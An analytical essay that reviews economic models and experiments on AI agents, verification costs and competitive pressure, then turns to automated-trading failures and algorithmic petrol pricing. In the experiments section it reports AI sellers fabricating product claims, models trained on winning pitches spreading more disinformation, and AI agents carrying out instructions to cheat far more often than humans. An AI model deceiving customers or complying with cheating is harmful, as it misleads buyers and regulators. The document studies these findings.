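Here *w* is the wage. The feedback latency t_fb(i) is the time until the true result of the task is known. A programmer sees some coding errors within milliseconds, while an investor in start-ups may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. Catalini and colleagues treat long waits as expensive even if the checking takes an hour, because the person who approved the work stays responsible for it until the result is known. S_nm is the stock of human experience that nobody has yet turned into data.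 This experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee how a decision will turn out.

A company saves money by automating a task when c_A(i) is less than *w*. It can afford to verify the task when c_H(i) is less than *B*, its verification budget, which is the most it will pay for a check. These two comparisons sort tasks into four zones:

- In the safe industrial zone, AI is cheaper than a person and the company can afford to check it. Forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand might belong here, since the company knows by tomorrow night whether the forecast was right.
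- In the runaway risk zone, AI is cheaper but checking costs too much. A twenty-year plan for reinforcing the grid could be an example.
- In the human artisan zone, a person is still cheaper than AI and the company can afford to check the work, as with repairing a damaged line.
- In the pure tacit zone, AI is too expensive and so is checking. Judging which towns will accept a new power line in ten years' time might fit.

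Experience does not last by itself. In the model it grows with the time people spend on routine work (T_m) and on simulated practice (T_sim), and a fraction *d* of it disappears each year as people forget or retire. If nothing else changes, it settles at

S_nm = (T_m + T_sim) / d.

If AI takes over half of the routine work and people get no extra practice to make up for it, their experience eventually falls by half. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. The remaining experts also help AI replace them, because every correction they make to an AI system's work can become training data.

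The harm comes from AI work that is both unchecked and wrong:

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a.

L_a is the amount of AI labour that companies use, and s_v is the share of it that people can afford to verify. Alignment, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the AI's work matches what people intended. X_A is therefore zero if AI systems are perfectly aligned or if people can afford to verify all their work. Catalini and colleagues call X_A a "Trojan Horse" externality because the work passes automated tests and looks useful until the damage appears. One of their examples is an investment fund that earns steady returns by risking rare but ruinous losses.

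### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the wage *w* is 1, the budget *B* is 0.5 and experience S_nm is 1. Suppose also that mistakes take longer to appear in tasks that are harder to automate, so that t_fb(i) = i. Checking task *i* then costs *i*, so people can afford to check every task below 0.5. AI is cheaper than a person for every task below K_C.

| Situation | AI is cheaper for | People can afford to check | Unverified share of all tasks |
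|---|---|---|---|
| K_C = 0.6 | tasks below 0.6 | tasks below 0.5 | 0.1 |
| K_C rises to 1 | all tasks | tasks below 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S_nm then falls to 0.8 | all tasks | tasks below 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Liability then raises *B* to 0.8 | all tasks | tasks below 0.64 | 0.36 |

In the last row, checking task *i* costs *i*/0.8, which is below the new budget of 0.8 when *i* is below 0.64. This calculation doesn't show whether courts and insurers would raise budgets that much.

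X_A depends on the unverified share of the AI's own work, which is one sixth (0.1 out of 0.6) at K_C = 0.6. If companies use 60 units of AI labour and τ is 0.9, X_A is (1 − 0.9) × 1/6 × 60, or 1 unit. At K_C = 1, the unverified share is one half, so with 100 units of AI labour X_A is (1 − 0.9) × 1/2 × 100, or 5 units. The bad work grows fivefold while AI labour grows by two thirds.

Much of that growth comes from assuming that the next tasks to be automated are also those whose mistakes take longest to show up. If their mistakes instead show up soonest, with t_fb(i) = 1 − i, the unverified share of all tasks stays at 0.5 as K_C rises from 0.6 to 1, and the unverified share of the AI's own work falls from five sixths to a half. Catalini and colleagues treat the two costs as separate dimensions and do not specify how they are related, but they expect agents to move towards longer, higher-stakes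 tasks that are harder to check. This is plausible for a grid company, where a bad switching decision shows up in seconds and a bad investment plan takes a decade, but it needs evidence from each industry.

The effect of lost experience is also less certain than the table suggests, because the third row holds wages fixed. Elsewhere, Catalini and colleagues consider experts whose pay rises faster with experience than their speed does, so more experience makes checking more expensive. If that were true everywhere, losing experience would make checking cheaper. A shortage of experts could still raise the pay of those who remain, which would restore the table's result.

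### Do companies really use what they cannot check?

Catalini and colleagues write that unverified deployment becomes "privately rational", meaning that it is in each company's own interest, but their core model does not derive this. In the model, a task counts as deployed whenever AI is cheaper than a person, whether or not anyone can afford to check the result. Being unable to judge an agent's work never stops a company in the model from using it.

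A later part of the paper does give the company a decision. It chooses how much AI labour to use and how much to spend on checking, so as to maximise

profit = p·Y − C(B) − r_C·K_C − ℓ·X_A.

The company sells its output *Y* at price *p*. It pays C(B) for verification and r_C·K_C for computing, and it faces a liability of ℓ for each unit of bad AI work. Catalini and colleagues conclude that when ℓ approaches zero, companies cut verification to the minimum and fill the runaway risk zone with unmonitored agents.

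They reach that conclusion by taking the amount of AI labour as given and having the company minimise only verification spending plus liability. This leaves out revenue, even though only verified AI work adds to output in their production equation. A company that checked more would have more to sell, so it would do some checking even if ℓ were zero. The full problem therefore doesn't support the collapse as they state it. They present this part as a sketch and leave the complete treatment to a later version.

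Catalini and colleagues describe bad AI work as indistinguishable from good work until it fails. If customers pay the same for both, checking brings in no extra revenue and the simplified problem is the right one. Their conclusion then holds for products whose faults appear long after the sale, but not for those that customers can judge for themselves.

They also sketch a race between countries. Each country wants high capability for itself and low capability for its rival, and alignment slows progress, so both cut alignment to the minimum. But the formula gives alignment no value of its own, so the countries lose nothing by cutting it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the racers lose everything if there is a disaster, and teams sometimes choose complete safety.

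### When checking pays for itself

A company that loses money through its own mistakes has a reason to check its work without being told to. Suppose an engineer charges a grid company $100 to write a switching plan, an AI agent charges $5, and an engineer charges $40 to check the agent's plan. One unchecked plan in a thousand causes a failure that a check would have prevented.

If a failure costs the company $20,000, it expects to lose $20 on each unchecked plan. That is less than the $40 check, so it skips the check. If a failure costs the company $60,000, the expected loss is $60 and it pays for the check. In both cases a failure might also cost households $1 million, or $1,000 per plan, but this doesn't affect the company's choice. Now suppose a check costs $200 and the company expects to lose $120 on each unchecked plan. Its cheapest option is to keep the engineer and not use the agent.

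Let *E* be the loss that the company itself expects from leaving a task unchecked. Assuming that a check catches every error, a company that cares only about profit uses unchecked AI work when

E < c_H(i) and c_A(i) + E < w.

The left-hand condition is very similar to the one in Catalini and colleagues' core model, with *E* in place of the budget *B*. The right-hand condition differs because they compare c_A(i) with the wage and leave out the expected loss.

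The difference can be large. In the worked example with K_C = 1 and S_nm = 1, if *E* is 0.5, the same as *B*, any task above 0.5 costs more than 0.5 to automate, plus 0.5 in expected losses, so a person at a wage of 1 is cheaper. The unverified share falls from 0.5 to zero, and people keep the harder half of all tasks.

Cheaper AI can undo this. At K_C = 2, no task costs more than 0.5 to automate, and the unverified share returns to 0.5. So a company's self-interest may only delay unchecked deployment, and it prevents such deployment permanently only for tasks where the company's own expected loss is at least as large as the wage it would pay a person. That might well be the case when a grid company decides whether an agent may operate its main switches, but probably not when it decides how many trainees to hire.

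*E* is largest when mistakes are expensive for the company, easy to trace and quick to appear. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to hire expert checkers where failures are expensive, such as in health care, financial services and defence. They note that the first popular AI products generated chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which users can check in seconds. *E* is smaller when the company can't be made to pay damages, when the harm falls on strangers, or when it arrives after the responsible manager has left.

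Buyers can also give sellers a reason to check AI work. Catalini and colleagues predict that customers will pay more for AI work that comes with a trustworthy record of how it was made, and that some sellers will compete by promising to cover losses. But if buyers cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones, the careless ones can charge less and drive the others out. Whether the market rewards checking depends partly on whether anyone can prove it was done.

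Checking also produces tools and knowledge that competitors can use. A company that spends a year learning how grid agents fail may make every other grid safer, but it receives only part of the benefit. Catalini and colleagues conclude that companies will check less than is best for society unless they bear the full cost of their failures. This conclusion holds even for companies that do a lot of checking for their own sake, so it is better supported than the claim that verification collapses.

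Companies might instead use AI to check AI, which becomes very cheap as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the agent will miss the same mistakes, so the share of work that looks verified would rise while the quality fell. They model this danger as a penalty, which they assume is large. Its real size would depend on how different the two systems are, and a company could reduce it by buying them from separate developers or by testing plans against a physical model of the grid.

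Companies may keep people in charge even when AI makes better predictions. Catalini and colleagues cite work by Athey and colleagues (2020) in which giving an AI system authority over decisions leaves workers with less reason to gather information, because the AI will usually decide anyway. If the workers' information is valuable enough, the organisation earns more by leaving the decision to them. This purely commercial reason for human control disappears once the AI system can gather the same information itself.

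### What economists regard as unsettled

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for a handbook from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey what economists know about AI agents. Much of the chapter covers open questions, including which kinds of agent the market will produce. The value of an agent to one buyer can depend on which agents other buyers have. Some types may cooperate well with copies of themselves, and others may do well by exploiting a rival's agent. A developer could also attract customers by selling agents that keep prices high when every seller uses them. Economists have studied this for pricing software, but they have no general theory of which designs competition favours, so it is not yet clear whether the market will choose agents that people find easy to control.

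Hadfield and Koh do report one very bleak model, by Ely and Szentes (2023), in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some faulty machines multiply faster than the rest, and nobody can perfectly tell them apart from good ones. In every stable outcome, the faulty machines take over until machines produce only machines and people consume nothing. Prices cannot direct resources away from faulty machines that buyers fail to recognise. As in Catalini and colleagues' model, the problem starts because people cannot tell good work from bad. But Ely and Szentes's result depends on machines that help to make more of themselves, so it has little bearing on an agent that spreads only when another utility decides to buy it.

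Correlated failure is also hard to model. A thousand copies of one agent may all make the same mistake, whereas the independent mistakes of a thousand engineers partly cancel out. Economists can model how a failure spreads through banks or supply chains, but they usually start with a complete description of how each participant behaves. No such description exists for current AI agents, particularly in unfamiliar situations.

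The case for letting a person make the final decision depends on error rates that can change. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which several decision-makers handle a task in turn, and each may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. The decision-maker with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should go last. Suppose an engineer corrects 60 percent of errors and adds a new one in 2 percent of sound plans, while a checking program corrects 50 percent and adds one in 1 percent. The ratios are 30 and 50, so the program should go last. Hadfield and Koh expect people to hold that position for now, but don't think this is inevitable. They ask how much efficiency society would give up by insisting that a human decide last. A company has little reason to accept that loss if the benefit is to society as a whole, which stays able to correct its machines.

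Liability law poses a problem for any model that simply increases ℓ. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people responsible for harm they could not foresee or prevent. An agent with a very general instruction, such as to earn a million dollars, may do things that neither its owner nor its developer expected. One proposal is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does. Another is to let agents own assets that a court could seize. Economists have not worked out how each of these would change what developers build.

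Hadfield and Koh also suggest that agents may need something like a professional licence before they work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. A regulator would have to know what to test for. Regulators of cars and medicines can examine the finished product or rely on public science. But the largest AI models are too expensive for governments and universities to reproduce, and developers keep their data and training methods secret. Governments would need that information to decide whether to regulate, but they usually get it only after deciding what firms must do.

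## Experiments on competition and safety

Models of racing have to assume how competitors behave. Researchers have begun to test those assumptions by putting people and AI models into small artificial races and markets, where they can change one incentive and see how the participants respond.

### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them to play the race from their evolutionary model, in which a Safe move takes a company one step forward and an Unsafe move takes it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a few points each round, with more for Unsafe moves.

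A winner or tied player could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han expected players to choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels.

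The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages but not in the regressions, which cover 338 participants and adjust for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in more than risk, since about 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

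The payoffs may explain why the extra risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes a single Unsafe move wins outright and earns 110.4 points, unless there is a setback. One Unsafe move carries only one ninth of the maximum risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 103 points when the maximum is 60 percent and 99 points when it is 90 percent, still far more than the 59 points from a tie.

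The experiment suggests that a penalty that grows with each careless act may fail if one careless act is enough to win the market. A large fixed penalty for any Unsafe move might have worked better, but no group faced one, so the experiment gives little reason to think that raising a company's private costs never works. Players who expected to lose also had nothing to fear from a setback, much like a judgment-proof firm.

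After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. If a player had chosen Safe in the last round, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds that the player would now choose Unsafe by a factor of about 1.8, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into about 65 percent. But the researchers had planned to use a different type of regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that regression, the factor is only 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

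If companies do follow one another in this way, a penalty that restrains one of them could also restrain its rivals.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although it gave the paper its title. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This result is barely significant, and it isn't significant in a slightly different version of the regression. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction.

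Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure as well as individual risk. That may be right, but their experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition, because it had no comparison group of players who developed the technology without a rival.

### Training AI models to win customers

A company can also put competitive pressure on the AI system itself by training it on whatever sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models this way, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

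Each model wrote competing sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products sold on Amazon. A third AI model played 20 different customers and chose among the pitches, and El and Zou trained each model on the winning pitches. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' reasons. El and Zou repeated the procedure with election candidates and simulated voters, and with news posts and simulated readers. Another AI model then checked the messages for harmful content, and the percentages below are the shares it flagged.

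| Harmful content | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Also trained on reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
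| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

In their summary, El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media, where the rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 percent in relative terms, or about five more misleading pitches per thousand. That is a small change for one customer, but a company that sent a million pitches would send about 5,000 more misleading ones.

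Harm and commercial success did not always rise together. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, even though training made its posts more popular with the simulated readers. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose, even though the model trained on winners beat the untrained version in only 50.08 percent of comparisons. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated people. When they used only traits such as age and income, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

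El and Zou also asked real people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent. This shows that training on simulated customers can produce pitches that appeal to real people. El and Zou did not test whether false claims caused the preference, but such claims probably explain little of it, because the checker flagged only 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches. Even if all the flagged pitches had won, instead of the half expected by chance, they would have raised the win rate by only 1.3 percentage points. The actual rate was about 6 points above 50 percent.

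A company might therefore be able to remove the false claims and keep most of the extra sales. But it would first have to find those claims, and its sales figures would not show that anything was wrong. The simulated customers never received the product, so they could not discover that a watch case was not made of silicone and switch to another seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication.

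### Reputation and deposits

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated markets in which dishonest sellers could lose business later. The markets had 30 AI sellers and used four models and real product catalogues. Each seller saw only some of a product's true features and wrote a listing. Sellers invented very little when their products were distinctive, but when many offered the same thing, they fabricated at rates of 63 to 80 percent, despite an instruction to be honest.

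Yang and colleagues assume that the platform can't check the claims itself and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Each seller has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, and a lower reputation means fewer sales. After each round the platform subtracts a penalty

*P* = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

*D* is the seller's complaint rate and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. The threshold τ allows for the mistaken complaints that honest sellers receive. λ increases the penalty for sellers with good reputations, because buyers check their claims less carefully.

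The penalty protected buyers by taking sales away from dishonest sellers, while honest sellers kept all of theirs. Under a simpler penalty without a threshold, honest sellers kept only 91 percent of their sales.

But the penalty alone hardly changed what the AI sellers wrote. They became more honest only when the software followed a drop in their reputation with a note to watch their ratings and sales and reconsider what they had been doing. Fabrication then fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

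Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since the sellers lied when lying carried no penalty. However, when they showed a similar note in every round, sellers became honest even without a penalty, so the reminder itself may explain much of the honesty. Either way, an AI agent may not connect falling sales with its own conduct. A human manager who saw the sales figures might make that connection and change the agent's instructions, but the simulation did not include managers.

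The penalty also depends on misled buyers complaining more often than satisfied ones. In the main simulation, 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the penalty starts at a complaint rate of 7.5 percent. If misled buyers complained no more often than that, a seller could lie in every listing without being penalized. Buyers of a phone case can easily tell that it leaks, but households that lose power usually can't tell which company's software caused the blackout. Their complaints would therefore be a poor guide to which supplier was careless.

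A deposit gives buyers a stronger remedy than reputation alone. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a market that relied on reputation with one where sellers could also back their claims with a deposit. The AI model GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers in both markets. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality product as a good one. In the second market, a seller could deposit $8 to back a claim about a product, and lost the deposit if a buyer paid $1 to challenge the claim and proved it false.

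If buyers successfully challenge a share *q* of false claims, a seller who lies and places a deposit expects to earn 6 − 8*q* dollars. An honest seller earns $4, so honesty pays better once buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

Counterfeit sales averaged 45.8 per run with reputation alone and 14.0 when sellers could offer deposits. Honest trade also grew, and both buyers and sellers were better off. Reputation was weakest near the end of the game. When Lei and colleagues asked the sellers about their plans, all of those in the reputation-only market intended to cheat before leaving. Lei and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar pattern among human sellers on eBay, who received 44 percent more negative feedback before they left the site. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which deposits reduced cheating by AI sellers who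 faced human buyers.

Deposits worked less well when messages told the sellers that they were in a price war. Counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without, but each figure comes from only five runs, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. Lei and colleagues conclude that pressure on profit margins makes deposits less effective, but the platform fixed all prices, so the sellers faced no actual price competition.

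Unlike in the main comparison, the sellers in these tests could also talk to one another. Counterfeit sales in the reputation-only market were below 10 in every test, down from 45.8 in the main comparison. Nobody has explained this drop, which is larger than the one deposits produced.

### When the customer gains from dishonesty

Complaints and deposits work because the buyer is the person the seller cheats. But when a company uses an AI agent to mislead a regulator or avoid a safety cost, the company benefits from the agent's dishonesty.

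Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a simple game. Participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning one cent for a 1 and up to six cents for a 6. About 95 percent of those who reported for themselves were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine:

- If they had to write a rule for each number, about 75 percent asked for honest reports.
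- If they chose example data to train the machine, about 50 percent chose honest data.
- If they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy.

The dial let people profit from lies without telling the machine to lie. Managers give AI agents goals in a similar way. A grid company could tell an agent to cut congestion costs, and the agent could then run a line too close to its limit without anyone ordering it to.

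In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both humans and AI models. In the die game, they asked both for about the same amount of cheating. But across that game and a second one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95 percent of these instructions in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game.

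These refusals are direct evidence for one claim in the gradual disempowerment argument, that people in an organisation restrain it because they can refuse. A company that replaces these people with obedient software loses that restraint, even if its managers stay as honest as before.

Köbis and colleagues tried to reduce cheating by adding warnings to the models' instructions. In the die game, three of the four models still mostly cheated unless the warning explicitly banned misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's instructions. A developer could hardly write such a ban for every task in advance, and a company that wanted to cheat would have no reason to add one.

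Competition between agents could make matters worse. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw agents' past reports before choosing one to work for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Reputation gave participants the information that customers in a market need, and they used it to reward cheating. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier study that found a similar pattern without AI, in which people who hired others to share out money tended to choose those who would give the least away.

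Yet in that paper's own experiment, delegation had the opposite effect. People who delegated to artificial agents became more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) found that people behaved less fairly and cooperatively when they knew that AI had taken over the other person's decision. But they behaved no worse when that person had chosen to delegate to the AI than when the AI had taken over at random. When participants could delegate secretly, they did so 42 percent of the time, and this did no measurable further harm.

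Delegation does not always make people behave worse. It seems most dangerous when a person can profit by setting a vague goal while someone else bears the loss. In a shared-loss game, however, the person who delegates also loses if the group fails.

Disclosure is a milder remedy than a penalty, and the evidence that it works is weak. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), people used dishonest advice as an excuse to lie for money even when they were told it came from an algorithm. That experiment disclosed the source to the person who might cheat, whereas disclosure rules often inform customers or regulators, who may have more reason to act on the information.

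### From games to companies

The players in the race were individuals recruited online who could earn a bonus of at most £5. A company's directors might be more careful than the players, because lawyers and colleagues can object to their decisions and they could lose the business. But they might also be less careful, because they can share the blame with one another and may have shareholders demanding growth.

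The simulated markets leave out other checks on dishonesty. Customers in El and Zou's simulation had to prefer one of two pitches, so a seller lost nothing if both were misleading. Buyers in Lei and colleagues' simulation could decline to buy, which makes that market more realistic, but nobody in any of these simulations could sue, call a journalist or ask a regulator to investigate. Without these checks, the simulations may exaggerate how much dishonesty would persist in a real market. They may also understate the danger to critical systems, since most of the victims in these markets are customers, who can at least see what they bought.

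The AI models are also older or smaller than those companies can buy in late 2026. Newer models may refuse more requests to cheat, or may be better at hiding their cheating.

These experiments measure speed and honesty, but their largest gap is that they don't measure whether people keep the ability to take back control of critical systems. A version of the race could test this by letting each player pay a little every round to keep a manual backup that matters only if the AI fails. It would show whether players drop the backup as soon as a rival does, even when a failure would lose them the whole prize. That choice would be much closer to the one a grid company faces when it considers whether to keep training its engineers.

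## Earlier automation in finance, pricing and welfare

Automated trading, petrol pricing and welfare debt collection all operated in societies with courts, regulators and journalists, which the simulated markets lacked. Each harmed people in ways that investigators or economists later worked out in detail. Most of the software was far simpler than an AI agent, but the organisations that used it still had to decide how fast to act and how much to check.

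### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. In Eastern time, events went as follows:

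- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it holds. The program aims to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- **2:32 to 2:41.** High-frequency traders, whose computers hold a position only briefly, buy many of the contracts. Other traders buy contracts and sell the matching shares, which carries the fall into the stock market.
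- **2:41 to 2:45:27.** Fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and the price drops by more than 5 percent.
- **2:45:28.** Offers to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the morning's level. The exchange's software stops trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes. The E-mini steadies and begins to recover.
- **2:40 to 3:00.** More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds go through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Many come from small investors' orders.
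- **3:08.** The E-mini is almost back where it started.

The fund could have arranged a single large sale or had a person manage the order, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Instead, it used a program that sold faster when volume rose. High volume normally means plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from fast traders selling to one another, which the CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* calls "hot potato volume". Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts around until volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, although no new buyer has arrived. The program kept selling until 2:51 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

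The crash did not require a malfunction. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of every E-mini trade over four days. As prices fell, high-frequency traders kept to much the same pattern as on the previous three days. These firms rarely hold large positions. Even combined with those of slower intermediaries, their net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders, who had no duty to keep buying, sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further.

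It makes sense for any one firm to limit its holdings, but when every firm does so, a very large seller runs out of buyers. Some of the loss then falls on people who had nothing to do with the sale, which is an externality. The usual market penalties hardly applied to the fast traders, because they had not cheated a customer or lost control of their software.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading after an extreme price movement so that buyers have time to return. The one that stopped the E-mini's fall belonged to a private company, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. It pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the price more than six index points, roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. An auction then sets a new starting price.

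People who trust markets can fairly count this safeguard as a success, because exchanges have a commercial reason to install one: traders avoid exchanges where prices make no sense. But all E-mini trading happens on one exchange, while US shares trade on many competing ones. If only one exchange pauses trading in a share, orders may move to its rivals, so the pause works properly only if every exchange observes it.

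In May 2010, Chilton called for standardised trading halts in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. According to WatersTechnology, a pilot of circuit breakers began that June, and new procedures for cancelling trades followed in September. Since 2013, US exchanges have also halted all share trading, usually for 15 minutes, when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below its previous close.

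These rules have not ended sudden crashes. Kirilenko and colleagues mention one in October 2014 in the market for US government bonds, which the share-trading rules do not cover. On 24 August 2015, many exchange-traded funds fell far below the value of the shares they held. Encyclopedia.pub describes the post-2010 rules as inadequate to protect investors that day.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

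Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, mainly harmed itself. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg broke a large order into small ones, and a counter was supposed to stop it once the large order was filled. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

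On 1 August, the faulty server received 212 customer orders. It kept sending small orders without limit and made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff were watching throughout. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

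Knight lost heavily in the market, and within a year its parent company had combined with another firm, GETCO. The $12 million penalty that the SEC (2013) announced was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost. Knight's trading also affected outsiders. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight made up over half the trading in them, so some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

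Yet the prospect of such a loss had not led Knight to double-check the installation, a simple and very cheap precaution that the SEC found could have revealed the missed server. At a cost of, say, $500, the check would have been worth paying for even if the chance of a $460 million loss was only about one in a million. Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks traded on leftover test data, but it fixed little beyond that particular fault.

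The Knight case weakens the argument that companies check their work whenever a mistake would cost more than the check. To make that comparison, a company has to know roughly how likely the mistake is. Knight had not considered that its order software might malfunction, and a larger fine would probably not have changed that.

Regulation did not prevent the loss either. The SEC's market access rule, which has applied since July 2011, requires brokers to have *pre-trade risk controls*, which must block an order before it reaches an exchange if it appears to be an error or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight's staff concluded that the firm complied, and its chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012. The SEC brought its first case under the rule only after Knight's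 loss.

A properly enforced rule would have helped because it requires a specific control, whether or not managers can imagine the accident it prevents. It also protects other traders, whose losses a broker has little reason to consider. But where the firm assesses its own compliance, it can still overlook the same risks it would have overlooked without the rule.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Trading errors are easy to see once they happen, but software that raises prices can work as its owners hope while customers pay a little more every week.

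Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record listed which stations used it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in each station's pricing behaviour, such as how often it changed its price and how quickly it responded to a rival. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widespread.

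Comparing users with non-users could still mislead, because a station might buy the software when its local market was already changing. Assad and colleagues addressed this by using adoption decisions made at brand headquarters. When a headquarters adopts the software for its whole network, each station becomes more likely to adopt it, for reasons that have little to do with its local market. The method would fail if brands that adopted the software also changed something else about their stations at the same time.

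In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and her co-authors estimated these effects on margins, meaning the difference between a station's price and its costs:

| Local market | Effect of adopting the software |
|---|---|
| A station with no local competitor | No increase |
| Stations with local competitors, on average | Margins up 9 percent |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change in the market's margins |
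| Two stations, both adopt | Margins up 28 percent |

If the software had simply been better at predicting demand, a station without competitors should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, and two of the economists, Clark and Ershov, interpret it that way. They had no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software firm had behaved anticompetitively.

A 28 percent rise in a margin of 8 cents a litre adds just over 2 cents. A driver who fills a 50-litre tank pays about €1.10 more and has no way of knowing why. If both stations in town use the software, switching stations doesn't help. Both owners are better off, so neither has a reason to stop using it. A new station could undercut them, but building one is expensive, and its owner might buy the same software.

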